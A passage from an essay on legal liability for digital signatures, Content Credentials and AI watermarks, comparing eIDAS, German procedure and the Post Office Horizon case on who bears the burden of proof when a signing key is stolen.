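| Resistance to forgery | Companies must test for it, with no minimum score | Not required | Required of the signing device |
| Protection of keys | Required for signing keys, with exceptions | Not required | Required |
| Notice of a stolen key | Not required | Not required | Within 24 hours if the authority suffers a significant breach |

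Content Credentials already have certificate authorities and revocation, so the duties of care and notice would transfer fairly easily. The duty to check would be harder to transfer while many tools accept revoked certificates by default. It would be reasonable to hold a tool's publisher responsible for that default, but unfair to blame a newspaper reader.

Compensation would be harder to arrange. A customer with a forged contract can add up his losses, but a forged news photograph may slightly mislead a million people, and the person it shows, who is harmed most, never relied on the signature. Watermarks have no certificate authority, so a duty to give notice would have to fall on the AI company.

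### Evidence to weigh or proof to rebut

A mark can be treated as one piece of evidence among others, as in the editor's calculation, with the accuser having to prove the accusation. Alternatively, a valid mark can count as proof of origin unless the supposed source shows otherwise. eIDAS takes this second approach to qualified electronic seals, which are signatures made in an organisation's name. The law presumes that sealed data is intact and came from that organisation.

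The argument for putting the burden of proof on the holder of a key is that only the holder can protect it, and the holder also has the logs. If denying a signature were enough to disown it, nobody could rely on signatures, and companies would have less reason to protect their keys. But a theft may leave the victim with no evidence. Microsoft, with all its staff and logs, could not work out how it had lost its key, so a freelance photographer would have little hope of proving that somebody had copied hers from a camera she can't inspect.

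Presuming that a machine is right has contributed to wrongful convictions before. From 1999, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. This helped the Post Office convict hundreds of sub-postmasters over shortfalls that existed only in its faulty accounting software, Horizon. The sub-postmasters could not access the system's records to find the errors.

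German civil procedure takes a middle course, in which a valid qualified signature creates an appearance of authenticity that only facts raising serious doubts about who signed can overturn. A documented theft should meet that standard, but pointing out that keys sometimes get stolen should not. For media, the rule would suit an AI company that signs files in its own data centre and can search its records for the disputed one. It would suit a photographer only if the camera maker had to disclose thefts and flaws, because she would need those facts to challenge a forged signature.

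A watermark is a poor basis for any such presumption because it carries no date and outsiders can forge some kinds without the key. A school that finds a watermark in a student's essay has reason to ask for her drafts, and it should base its verdict on them.
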